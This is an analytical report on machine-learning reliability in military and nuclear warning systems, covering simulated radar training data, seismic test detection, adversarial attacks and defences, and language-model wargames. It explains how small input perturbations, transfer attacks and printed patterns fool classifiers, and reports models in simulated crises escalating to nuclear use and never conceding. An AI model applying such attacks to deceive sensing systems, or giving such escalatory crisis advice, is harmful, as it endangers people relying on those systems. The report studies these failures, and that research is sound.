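A model trained on sound data can still fail when live data differ from its training data. In *Known Unknowns*, a United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) report, Holland Michel (2021) writes that an autonomous weapon needs live data that are complete, relevant and accurate, and that match the data its developers used to build and test it. Such data are hard to get in war, so a system may perform worse in the field than in testing.

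In *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021) list the most common faults as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and differences between development data and live data. Nuclear false alarms provide examples of three of these. In 1995, Russia's radar crew had incomplete data because Norway's launch notice never reached them. In 1979, NORAD's screens showed false data from a test. At Thule, the radar detected real echoes from the moon, but nobody had prepared the computer for them. Such a mismatch between development data and live data is the hardest of these faults to notice, because every reading can be genuine.

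Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an October 2020 sales presentation in which a military sensor company demonstrated software for telling military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the software marked a person walking through a car park and a tree as identical targets. Soldiers can watch for a fault like this if they know about it, but they have no reason to watch for one that never appeared in testing. Holland Michel gave the magazine the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports few civilians in an area, leaving soldiers to act on the report without time to check it. An officer with two or three minutes to judge a launch warning would have similarly little chance to check it.

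A UNIDIR press release (2021) quotes Holland Michel as saying that autonomous systems are unique because their failures are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". "Unique" is too strong, because Thule's computer followed written rules and its designers did not foresee echoes from the moon either. However, an engineer can read a written rule and work out what it will do with an unexpected echo. This is rarely possible with the millions of fitted numbers in a learning system, so engineers have to rely heavily on experiments to find out how it will respond.

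### Why developers turn to simulation

The usual remedy for scarce data is to generate synthetic data. *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023) explains why this appeals to armed forces. A simulator can show a tank from any angle, in any light and at any distance, and label every image automatically. It can also produce events that no sensor has recorded. Real military data are often badly organised as well as scarce. In an American survey that Deng cites, only 13% of active-duty personnel said their agency had the systems to label data effectively.

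Synthetic data can also expose a classifier's weaknesses. Deng describes an experiment at the US Army Research Laboratory in which a classifier did worse on images taken from directly above, possibly because it had been trained on ground-level images. The Air Force had a similar problem when the viewing angle changed in a target-recognition test. Once developers know which angles are missing from the training data, they can use a simulator to produce those images cheaply.

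Developers can generate synthetic data by copying the statistical properties of a real data set or by using knowledge of how something works. Deng's example of the second method is a physics-based simulation of weighted dice. Developers of launch-detection software can use both methods, since they have recordings of real rockets and understand how rocket plumes radiate heat. Developers of software that judges hostile intent can't use either with much confidence, because they have no recorded nuclear attack to copy and no physical laws that describe how a leader decides to start a war.

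Even a simulation of something well understood differs slightly from reality. Deng calls this difference the "reality gap" and warns that sophisticated models often learn to exploit small discrepancies in a simulator. Suppose every simulated launch has a perfectly smooth rise in brightness, while real recordings of harmless events all contain sensor noise. A model could learn to treat smoothness as the sign of a launch and get excellent test scores. It would miss a real launch, because that recording would contain noise too. Adding more launches from the same simulator would strengthen the model's reliance on smoothness. UNIDIR has called synthetic data "no panacea", partly because it can aggravate the problems it is meant to solve.

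### Training on simulated radar images

Radar researchers have measured the reality gap by training models on simulated images and testing them on real ones. Most of this work uses synthetic aperture radar images of military vehicles. A vehicle's appearance on radar depends on the viewing angle, the ground beneath it, the position of its turret and whether it carries external fuel tanks. Researchers cannot collect real images of every combination, so they simulate them.

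In 2019, the Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, a set of 1,345 image pairs. Each pair has a measured and a simulated picture of the same type of vehicle from the same angle. In one common test, which *IRASNet* (2024) uses, researchers train a model on simulated pictures at elevation angles of 14° to 16° and test it on measured pictures at 17°. The model chooses among ten vehicle types, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

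The best methods have scored almost 95% on SAMPLE, but the test is unusually easy. Its pictures cover only 70 of the 360 degrees around each vehicle, and its makers used detailed information about the real vehicles to match the simulations to them. According to *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022), they also shifted the measured vehicles to the exact position of the simulated ones. An army could not do this in the field, since it would need a matching simulated picture of a vehicle it had not yet identified. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes that the simulated backgrounds still differ noticeably from real ground in speckle and brightness because they are uniform rough surfaces.

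A harder test uses MSTAR, an older set of measured images that shows ten types of vehicle from nearly every direction. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) and *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) report results on this test for models trained entirely on simulated images. The simulated images were made from ordinary 3D models from the internet, one for each vehicle type, which were not adjusted to match the test vehicles. The table compares these results with earlier ones that the two papers review.

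| Simulated training data | Measured test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SAMPLE, with several methods to improve generalisation | SAMPLE | almost 95% |
| SAMPLE methods in a slightly less favourable scenario | Measured images | 66% |
| One simulator, with variation based on physics | MSTAR | almost 71% |
| A newer simulator and training method | MSTAR | 86% |
| The same simulator, with 30 versions of the ground | MSTAR | 87% |
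| Two different simulators together | MSTAR | almost 88% |

The fall from almost 95% to 66% is the most useful warning for anyone buying such a system, because a modest change in the test caused it and a buyer could not have seen it from the first score. The figure comes from an earlier paper by the same group, which has an interest in showing that rival methods are fragile. Most of these researchers work at Scalian, the company that developed both simulators, one of them for the French defence ministry.

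Most of the later improvement came from making the training images more varied. Camus and colleagues randomly changed the background, resolution, sensor noise and vehicle position during training. They also added small disturbances designed to confuse the model, which is called adversarial training. Finally, they averaged the answers of five models, each run on 20 slightly shifted copies of every test image. One graphics processor produced 21,600 training images in under ten minutes.

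Camus and colleagues then studied one source of error, rough ground, in detail. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground before returning, so rough ground changes how the vehicle appears. Models whose training images did not allow for this variation lost more than 4% in accuracy. Training on 648,000 images with 30 different ground surfaces made models more robust. The researchers also expected that combining two simulators would let the errors of each offset some of the other's. One simulator searches the vehicle's shape for features that reflect strongly, and the other traces individual rays.

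At 87% accuracy, the model misidentifies about one vehicle in eight. That could be good enough to sort images for an analyst who will look at them anyway. Under the earlier base-rate calculation, a warning system would need a far lower error rate of one in 100,000 events, though the two tasks are too different to compare directly. The test is also easier than real use because every picture contains one of the ten known types, while a real analyst also receives pictures of tractors, wrecks and vehicles that nobody modelled.

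### Attacks that nobody simulated

Camus and colleagues could show that ground roughness mattered because they had real pictures to test against. Developers of a system for recognising the start of a nuclear war would have no real examples. If their simulator left out something important, tests on simulated data would not reveal it.

A simulator contains only the scenarios its designers put into it. If they believe, as Stanislav Petrov did, that a nuclear war would begin with many missiles, all their simulated attacks will begin that way. A model trained on those simulations learns to classify a single missile as harmless, so it would miss the kind of attack that the Russians feared in 1995, a single missile meant to blind their radars.

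Some invented numbers show how misleading the test results could be. Suppose the simulator covers 80% of the ways in which an attack might begin, and the model detects 99% of the attacks it covers and 20% of the others. Its overall detection rate is then

0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 20% = 83%.

The developers would measure a detection rate of 99%, because all their test attacks come from the simulator. Even 83% is optimistic if an opponent can guess which attacks the simulator leaves out, because the detection rate for those attacks is only 20%.

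Developers can randomly vary the number of missiles, the weather, the order of launches and the state of the sensors in a simulator, which may produce combinations that no planner would have written down. But they can only vary features they have thought to include. Deng suggests that simulations with many interacting agents could help armed forces prepare for unexpected situations. These simulations may well produce surprises, but people still choose how the simulated leaders and commanders behave.

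Having outsiders design attacks and adding a second simulator from a team with different assumptions would both widen the range of test cases, but neither would show how much was still missing. Combining two radar simulators helped Camus and colleagues in a similar way to adding a second simulator here.

### Nuclear tests and earthquakes

Seismologists have real examples of nuclear explosions to work with. States have carried out just over 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, most of them underground, while seismometers record tens of thousands of earthquakes every year. Telling explosions from earthquakes is therefore a good test of what learning systems can do when one class of events is rare and the labels are reliable.

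An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction and produces strong compression waves (P waves). In an earthquake, two masses of rock slide past each other and produce relatively strong shear waves (S waves). A high ratio of P to S waves therefore suggests an explosion. Seismologists used this ratio and other physical measurements long before they used machine learning.

Machine learning systems do very well when they have plenty of examples from one region. In 2019 Lisa Linville and colleagues reported that their neural networks separated explosions from earthquakes in Utah with over 99% accuracy. The explosions were mostly quarry blasts, which are common, and the networks had been trained on data from the region.

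Earthquakes and explosions are harder to tell apart in new regions because the rock between the event and the seismometer changes the waves. In 2022, Qingkai Kong and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by combining a neural network with physical measurements, including the ratio of P to S waves. The combination worked better in new regions than networks trained on the recordings alone. The physical measurements reflect a difference between earthquakes and explosions that holds more widely, whereas the network could learn details that only helped in the original region.

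In 2023, Louisa Barama and colleagues used recordings of actual nuclear tests to train a network that sorts P-wave recordings into nuclear explosions, earthquakes and noise. It identified over 95% of the signals in its validation set. They also tried it on North Korean tests that they had kept out of the training data and described the results as promising. Keeping whole explosions out of the training data gives a better check than splitting the recordings at random. One explosion recorded at 100 stations gives 100 examples of the same bomb in the same rock. A random split would put some of them in the training data and others in the test set, so the model would be partly tested on explosions it had already been trained on.

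North Korea's nuclear tests were also hard to classify with a rule based on physics. Explosions usually produce weak surface waves for their size, and seismologists have long used this to screen out earthquakes. The tests in 2006 and 2009 produced stronger surface waves than expected, so the established rule did not separate them cleanly from earthquakes, and seismologists later revised it. A method based on physics may generalise better than one fitted to examples, but it can still depend on features of the old test sites that nobody realised were specific to those sites.

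The work on nuclear tests is somewhat encouraging for developers of launch detectors, because a few hundred well-understood events, combined with physical knowledge, can help a great deal in building a detector. But unlike missile-warning crews, seismologists have hours or days to compare data from different stations and argue about an unusual event.

### How small changes fool a model

The experiments so far involve unintended differences, but an adversarial example is altered deliberately, and the change can be too small for a person to notice.

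The invented satellite classifier has only two inputs, brightness and speed, and is hard to fool in this way. A rocket with brightness 5 and speed 3 gets z = 4 and a score of 0.98. Because the weights are 1 and 2, lowering both inputs by 0.05 reduces z by only 0.15, and the score hardly changes.

Now suppose that the classifier looks at a picture with 10,000 pixels instead. Each pixel has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and the rocket again gets z = 4. An attacker changes every pixel by 0.05, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative ones. Each change reduces z by only 0.0005, but together they reduce it by

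10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5.

The value of z is now −1, so the score falls to 0.27 and no alarm sounds. Random noise of the same size would typically move z by only about 0.05, because most of the changes would cancel out. A model can therefore work well under ordinary sensor noise and still fail under a carefully chosen disturbance of the same size.

Deep networks are more complicated than this formula, but they often respond to very small changes in a similar way. An attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which way to change each input to do the most harm. Without a copy, the attacker can train a substitute, which will often make the same mistakes as the original if both learned from similar data.

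### A simulated battlefield commander

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023), from Purdue University and the Army Research Laboratory, tested this kind of attack on software that commands troops in the video game StarCraft II. They adapted the game to represent two American training scenarios. Their agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which they tried out actions and received rewards. An agent gained ten points for destroying an enemy unit and lost ten for losing one of its own.

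In one scenario, the agent had to attack across a dry riverbed with only two crossing points. In the other, it had to defend an area around Fort Irwin in California. At every step, it received a map of 256 by 256 pixels and a list of 287 numbers describing the units. The researchers trained agents by two methods, then altered the agents' inputs and recorded the results over 100 battles.

In most cases the median reward fell steeply even when the attacker could change each input by at most 0.05 or 0.08. Dabholkar and colleagues considered 0.1 the best compromise between damage and concealment. Under attack, the agent in the riverbed scenario sent troops to parts of the map with no enemies. Its aircraft, which were essential to winning, ended with about 2% of their health. The defending agent moved its troops away from an enemy it would otherwise have pursued.

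Small changes to the map caused most of the drop in performance, while small changes to the list of 287 numbers had only a minor effect. This is consistent with the 10,000-pixel calculation, since the map has over 65,000 pixels. But the map's size may not fully explain the difference, because the map also contains more important information about terrain and troop positions.

One agent resisted the attack surprisingly well, but it had also learned the task badly. The researchers then stopped another agent's training early and found that it, too, was harder to disrupt. The poorly trained agents tended to give the same orders when their inputs changed slightly, whether or not the orders were good. A buyer who compared agents only on resistance to attack could therefore choose the one that performs worse.

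The attacker in this experiment had a full copy of the agent's network and could change its observations before the agent received them. The experiment also took place inside a game. An opponent of a nuclear state would need to steal or imitate a secret model and break into its data links. In decision support, a planner would also see the recommendation before anyone acted on it. The planner might well notice troops heading for an empty valley, but a slightly worse ranking of strike options would be harder to notice.

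### Attacks through the physical world

An attack is more practical if it needs less access. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) examines an attacker who wants to fool a model trained on measured radar images but has only simulated images, not the model or its training data. In experiments on the SAMPLE dataset, disturbances designed on simulated images could also fool models trained on measured ones. The similarity between simulated and measured images that helps a defender train a model therefore also helps an attacker. But the researchers altered digital images, and a rival placing a real vehicle in a field cannot control every pixel of the resulting radar image.

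An attacker who changes the scene itself does not need to break into a data link. In 2022, Andrew Du and colleagues designed patterns on a computer, had them made and placed them on or beside parked cars. The patterns made a detector substantially worse at finding the cars in aerial photographs, although the researchers found that lighting, weather and distance complicated the attack. All three are greater problems for an attacker trying to fool a satellite.

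Simpler changes can also cause errors. Popular Science describes an experiment in which researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode sped up towards 85 mph. In another, a paper label with the word "iPod" made a model identify an apple as an iPod. People could see both changes, but the systems misread the sign and the apple without a person checking the result. An army trying to mislead satellite analysis needs a change that works from space more than one that people on the ground cannot see, and armies have long used visible decoys for this purpose.

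The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) studied such attacks in a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019. Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the government, contributed APRICOT, a set of over 1,000 photographs. The photographs show printed adversarial patterns in public places, from different distances and angles and in different light. The patterns worked much less reliably in these conditions than in digital tests, but some still made detectors report objects that were not there. They worked best on the detectors they had been designed for and only sometimes on others.

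APRICOT also reports that even methods not trained on examples of such attacks could often flag the patterns as unusual, which is encouraging for defenders. Effective physical patterns tend to look strange because they have to work in different light and from different angles. A decoy that imitates a real missile launcher would not stand out in this way.

### Defences and their costs

The most dependable defence against small disturbances is adversarial training, in which engineers repeatedly attack the model while it is learning and train it to give the right answer anyway. In 2017 Aleksander Madry and colleagues tried this on small photographs of ten kinds of object. Their network classified about 87% of the unaltered photographs correctly and about 46% under a strong attack. An ordinary network gets about 95% of the unaltered photographs right but almost none under that attack, so the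 protection somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered photographs.

By 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues had reached 74% accuracy under attack on the same photographs, using much larger models and far more computing. The attacker could change each colour value by only about 3% of its range. They projected that accuracy would level off at around 90% as models and computing grew further. Their human volunteers also scored only about 90%, partly because some altered pictures no longer clearly showed the original object. This is progress, but after years of work on one small collection of photographs, a model still got about a quarter of them wrong under attack.

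Adversarial training works well against the attacks that engineers tried but offers no guarantee against others. Certified defences guarantee that no input change below a certain size will alter the classification. In the satellite classifier with two inputs, for example, the rocket's z is 4, and changing both inputs by e can lower z by at most 3e. Changes smaller than 1.33 to each input therefore cannot bring z below 0, the point at which the score falls below 0.5.

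For large networks, the best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues put on a firm mathematical basis in 2019. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each and takes the most common answer. If a share p of all possible noisy copies gets that answer, no disturbance smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can change it. Here σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts the probability p into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58. R measures the total disturbance to the picture, by adding up the squares of all the changes and taking the square root.

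Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of a test set of ordinary photographs, against any disturbance with a total size below 0.5. By 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues had raised this to 71% by using a separate model to remove the noise before classification. But 0.5 is tiny, the size of a disturbance that changes one colour value in one pixel by half its range. A printed pattern or a decoy far exceeds this limit, so the certificate provides no protection against it. The calculation is also slow, since Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, and this would be awkward for a system whose main purpose is to save minutes.

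Another approach is to recognise unfamiliar inputs and refuse to classify them. This would have suited the moon echoes at Thule, but it is less reliable than one might expect. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles to estimate how probable a picture is. The models rated pictures of house numbers as more probable than the photographs. Deliberate attacks are even harder to detect. In 2017 Carlini and David Wagner examined ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and evaded all of them by designing attacks with the detector in mind.

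Published defences are often broken by later attacks, so buyers should be cautious about any claim of protection. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke or seriously weakened 13 published defences, most of which had already been tested with attacks designed for that purpose. GARD's most lasting products were tools for testing, including a shared platform on which researchers could try attacks and defences under the same conditions. A defence ministry can use such tools to reject weak defences, but passing the tests does not show that a system can withstand attacks the testers did not try.

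A system that refuses to judge some events can overload the officers who must judge them instead. Suppose it passes 5% of 1,000 events a year to an officer, or about one a week, which a crew could easily handle. If a crisis with jamming, dispersed forces and damaged sensors raised the number of events to 500 a day, and the system passed on 60% of them, officers would have to judge 300 a day just when they had the least time, after years of dealing with one difficult case a week. An opponent could cause the same overload on purpose by making many harmless things look strange. Silence from the system would be even worse if officers took it to mean that nothing was happening, so the system would have to report "unknown" as clearly as it reported an attack.

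DARPA has since started a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), which is meant to create a team that attacks military AI under realistic conditions. According to a description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, DARPA started it because researchers have usually tested attacks "with relatively pristine control compared to what might be expected on a battlefield". The description includes no results. The team could find that attacks fail outside the laboratory, that defences fail there, or both.

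### Infrared launch detection

Launch detection has some natural protection against small disturbances, because a distant rocket appears to a warning satellite as only a small bright spot. If the software reduces the spot to a few measurements, an attacker cannot combine thousands of invisible changes, as in the picture with 10,000 pixels. A rival that cannot break into the data link can change only what happens on the ground or in the air, and a rocket must still burn a great deal of fuel to fly.

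Certified bounds would be more useful here than for photographs, because a limit on brightness or speed has a physical meaning. Engineers could calculate how much dimmer a plume would have to be for the system to miss it, and ask rocket specialists whether that is possible. The guarantee would cover only that part of the software. It would not cover a new type of motor or a decoy as hot as a rocket.

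The reality gap does carry over to missile warning. In the radar experiments, models made errors when the simulated ground was too uniform. The equivalent for an infrared satellite is sunlit cloud, which caused the Soviet false alarm in 1983. Developers today can test simulated plumes and clouds against years of real recordings, as the radar researchers tested their simulations on MSTAR. They can also borrow the seismologists' method by leaving whole launch sites or rocket types out of the training data, then testing the system on them. They cannot predict the system's error rate from the accuracy figures for vehicles or photographs.

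The results apply more directly to indications-and-warning analysis. Its software may have to find missile launchers in large satellite images, and the launchers' owner decides where to park them, what to put on them and what to leave beside them. The owner can also make changes weeks in advance and watch for a reaction. A rival would probably find it easier to mislead a nuclear power's machine-learning software that looks for launchers leaving their bases than software that looks for rocket plumes.

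## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Software that finds rocket plumes or missile launchers needs labelled examples of them to work, but a language model can attempt a new task without any. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of American commanders in Europe who enter data on recent Russian troop movements into a model and get back options for deterring Russia. This ability makes language models attractive for option planning and advice on response, the two functions with the least data to learn from.

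A language model still depends on data, but in ways that are harder to see. Its pre-training text includes military history, doctrine, thrillers and contaminated web text that the filters missed. Developers then tune the model, usually with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the highly rated ones. Raters can judge whether advice on a nuclear crisis is clear and cautious, but not whether it would have prevented a war. Developers of the leading models also publish little about either stage, so outsiders mostly study how the models behave, using war games.

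### Eight nations and fourteen days

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested four tuned models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat) and GPT-4-Base, which had not been tuned for safety or for following instructions.

In each game, eight copies of one model ran eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. Every day, each copy wrote private reasoning and then chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. It could also send messages. GPT-3.5 then described the consequences for everyone. The researchers ran ten games per model from each of three starting points (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 games. The table shows the share of actions in the neutral games that were escalatory.

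| Model | Non-violent escalation | Violent escalation | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.7% | 0.03% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.8% | 2.6% | 0.20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.0% | 2.0% | 0.21% |
| GPT-4-Base | 11.6% | 5.7% | 7.1% |

The study's often-cited finding that all five models escalated depends partly on how it scored actions. An act of de-escalation scored −2, posturing 4, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60, so a nation that made one peace offer and one show of force had a positive score. Average scores rose between the start and end of the games, but most of these increases were not statistically significant. The sudden jumps are more troubling for anyone who wants to rely on such a model. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose by more than half in a single day, and Rivera and colleagues found no pattern that would have predicted it.

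The contrast between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base is the best evidence here on tuning. GPT-4 used no nuclear weapons in 30 games, while GPT-4-Base used them about 20 times per game. These results do not clearly show that the untuned model preferred nuclear war, because it sometimes wrote "blahblah blahblah blah", copied out the instructions or recited the opening text of *Star Wars* where it should have given its reasoning. An agent that picked at random from 27 actions would choose each one about 4% of the time, so much of GPT-4-Base's 7% nuclear share could be due to confusion. Tuning may have made GPT-4 more cautious, or it may mainly have enabled the model to play the game properly.

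Rivera and colleagues also changed the prompt in seven ways for three of the tuned models. None of the changes significantly altered the average escalation score. However, GPT-3.5 chose significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions when the researchers removed the nations' goals, and possibly when they told it that the game was only a simulation. Even in the neutral games, one nation had the goal of regaining its historic borders by all available means, including military intervention.

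### Comparison with national-security experts

Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national-security experts, who played a wargame in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams of six in the same game, with 80 games for each version of the set-up. In the scenario, an American carrier group faced Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Players first set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then responded after it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Their most escalatory options were conventional strikes and invasion, so the game did not directly test decisions about nuclear use.

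GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the new weapon choose targets automatically. In the second move there was no clear pattern. These results are more mixed than the claim, in ChinaTalk's introduction to its conversation on nuclear weapons and AI, that AI systems are "more trigger-happy than humans" in war games. The designers made sure that no action was best, so a difference from the experts is not necessarily a mistake.

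In some games, the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. With these priorities, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o less often chose to hold fire unless fired upon. An officer who added an instruction to avoid escalation would probably not expect this result. The models may have been following the first priority at the expense of the third.

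Lamparth and colleagues also varied how much discussion the models wrote out before choosing. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became more aggressive when they simulated a discussion, which brought them closer to the experts, while GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts. Describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the choices, although it should have changed them greatly. The simulated players also hardly ever disagreed, even when told to. That the format of the discussion affected the choices more than the players' personalities did is worrying for anyone using such a model to predict how a particular foreign leader will respond.

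### Different advice in answer to the same question

A menu of actions hides much of the variation in what a model would recommend. For *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) therefore had models write free-form advice to the president in a slightly modified version of the Taiwan game. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four OpenAI models. They gave each model the same prompt 20 times and repeated this process 20 times.

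Software compared every pair among twenty answers, 190 pairs in all, and estimated how much the two texts differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. The researchers first checked this score on ordinary questions and answers. Replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the wording similar 0.37. They took a score of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning. All five models were far more inconsistent than rewording alone would explain. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent.

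Some of this variation comes from a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely word, so the same prompt should give the same answer. Shrivastava and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could cause more inconsistency than randomness had caused at temperatures above 0. An officer using a model at temperature 0 might therefore trust its stable answer without knowing that a different phrasing of the question could produce another plan.

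Inconsistent advice is not always bad advice, since two competent generals can recommend different things. But a staff can ask a general to defend a plan against the alternative, whereas if it sees only one of a model's answers, it does not know there is an alternative. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that measuring inconsistency could have a practical use, because other research has found that inconsistent answers often indicate low confidence or invented facts. Software could ask the model the same question many times in different words and show officers how much the answers differ. As with several copies of an image classifier, agreement would not show that the answer was right.

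### Frontier models in 2026

The models in these studies are now old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as leaders of two rival superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. He ran 21 games with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides moved at the same time. Each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

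In 95% of the games, at least one side reached or passed the level of limited nuclear use. This figure partly mixes nuclear use with threats of it, because two of the options above that level are threats against cities. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of a rule that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a nuclear-level choice with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal, even when losing.

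GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most between scenarios. It reached the level of limited nuclear use in only one of its six open-ended games, but in all eight games with a deadline. Payne suspects that RLHF made the model reluctant to escalate, but that pressure could overcome this reluctance. He acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. If he is right, a safety test without a deadline would have been misleading about the model.

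The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories from those without. In one, players were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were reminded of the nuclear taboo and then told that all options must be considered. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story, so GPT-5.2 may have become more aggressive partly because its briefing recommended aggression.

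The rules also rewarded escalation. Whichever side chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so one side could win by launching an all-out attack alone. The models were not shown the numerical values of their options, but they were shown the results of earlier turns. Refusing to make concessions is a sensible way to play this game, though it may not be sensible in a real crisis.

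Still, the rules did not force escalation, and the choice of model clearly also mattered. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other for 40 turns in a dispute over alliances without going beyond nuclear signalling. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the crisis escalated rapidly, peaking at a strategic nuclear threat.

GPT-4 and Claude 2 used no nuclear weapons in the 2024 game, while their successors used them readily in Payne's 2026 game. Because the games differed, these results can't show whether newer models are more dangerous. In the 2024 game, eight nations could trade and form alliances, while in Payne's, two enemies competed over territory. Showing a trend would require running old and new models through the same game with the same prompts. Newer versions have since replaced all three models Payne tested.

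*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extends the method of Rivera and colleagues to plausible future conflicts and adds measures of legal and moral risk. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests leading models in scenarios about proliferation, non-proliferation and arms control as well as escalation. A June 2026 position paper, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, concludes that no method yet exists to verify whether an advanced model's decisions will lead to catastrophic escalation.

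### Whether models learn escalation from the strategic literature

Rivera and colleagues suggested that models may learn to escalate from the work of international relations scholars, who write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down. They presented this as a hypothesis for future experiments to test. Payne similarly suggests that models may be influenced by Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and mentions two alternatives, that models lack human fear or that they simply calculate.

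The existing games fit the hypothesis but give it little support. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base presumably learned from much the same text, but only GPT-4-Base, which was untuned, used nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 was trained on the same literature in its open-ended games as in its deadline games. That literature may well have supplied the arguments for escalation, since Payne's models generated fluent text about credibility and escalation ladders. It probably supplied the arguments for restraint as well, so something else, such as tuning, the briefing or the rules, must have determined which prevailed.

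To separate the effect of the literature from that of the rules, researchers would have to vary the training text and the game independently. They could train two models that differ only in whether their data include strategic literature, tune them identically, and have both play under two sets of rules, one that rewards escalation and one under which escalation hurts both sides. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model trained on the literature uses nuclear weapons in 60% of games under the first rules and 20% under the second, while the other model does so in 50% and 15%. Changing the rules would then lower nuclear use by 35 to 40 percentage points and removing the literature by only 5 to 10, so the rules would be the main cause. If removing the literature had the much larger effect, the hypothesis that the literature causes escalation would have real support.

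Training a leading model twice would be extremely expensive, and a small one might play too badly for the result to mean much. A cheaper test would keep Payne's rules but describe the game as a price war between two companies. If the models still escalated at every turn and never conceded, writing about nuclear strategy in the training data could not be the main reason. Researchers could also keep the nuclear story and delete the sentences that recommend striking first.

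The right remedy for a defence ministry depends on the cause. If the cause is the training text, the ministry needs different data or further tuning, though Lamparth and colleagues warn that tuning on classified military material would shift a model's preferences without guaranteeing its behaviour. If the cause is the prompt, better instructions and testing with many wordings would help more.

### What a game can show about advice

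A fair objection to these studies is that a model, like a human player, may take risks in a war game that it would not take in reality, because nobody dies in the game. Rivera and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling the models that their actions would have real-world consequences. The objection applies less to Lamparth and colleagues' comparison of models with experts, because the experts also knew they were playing a game. But that comparison covers only a conventional crisis and models from 2024.

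Payne responds to the criticism that his Cold War setting primed the models. He argues that a recognisable setting lets them use relevant knowledge, and that the three models behaved very differently in the same setting, whichever side they played. This is good evidence that the setting did not determine everything, but it may still have made all three more willing to use nuclear weapons. Payne also notes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings, and Rivera and colleagues call their study a proof of concept.

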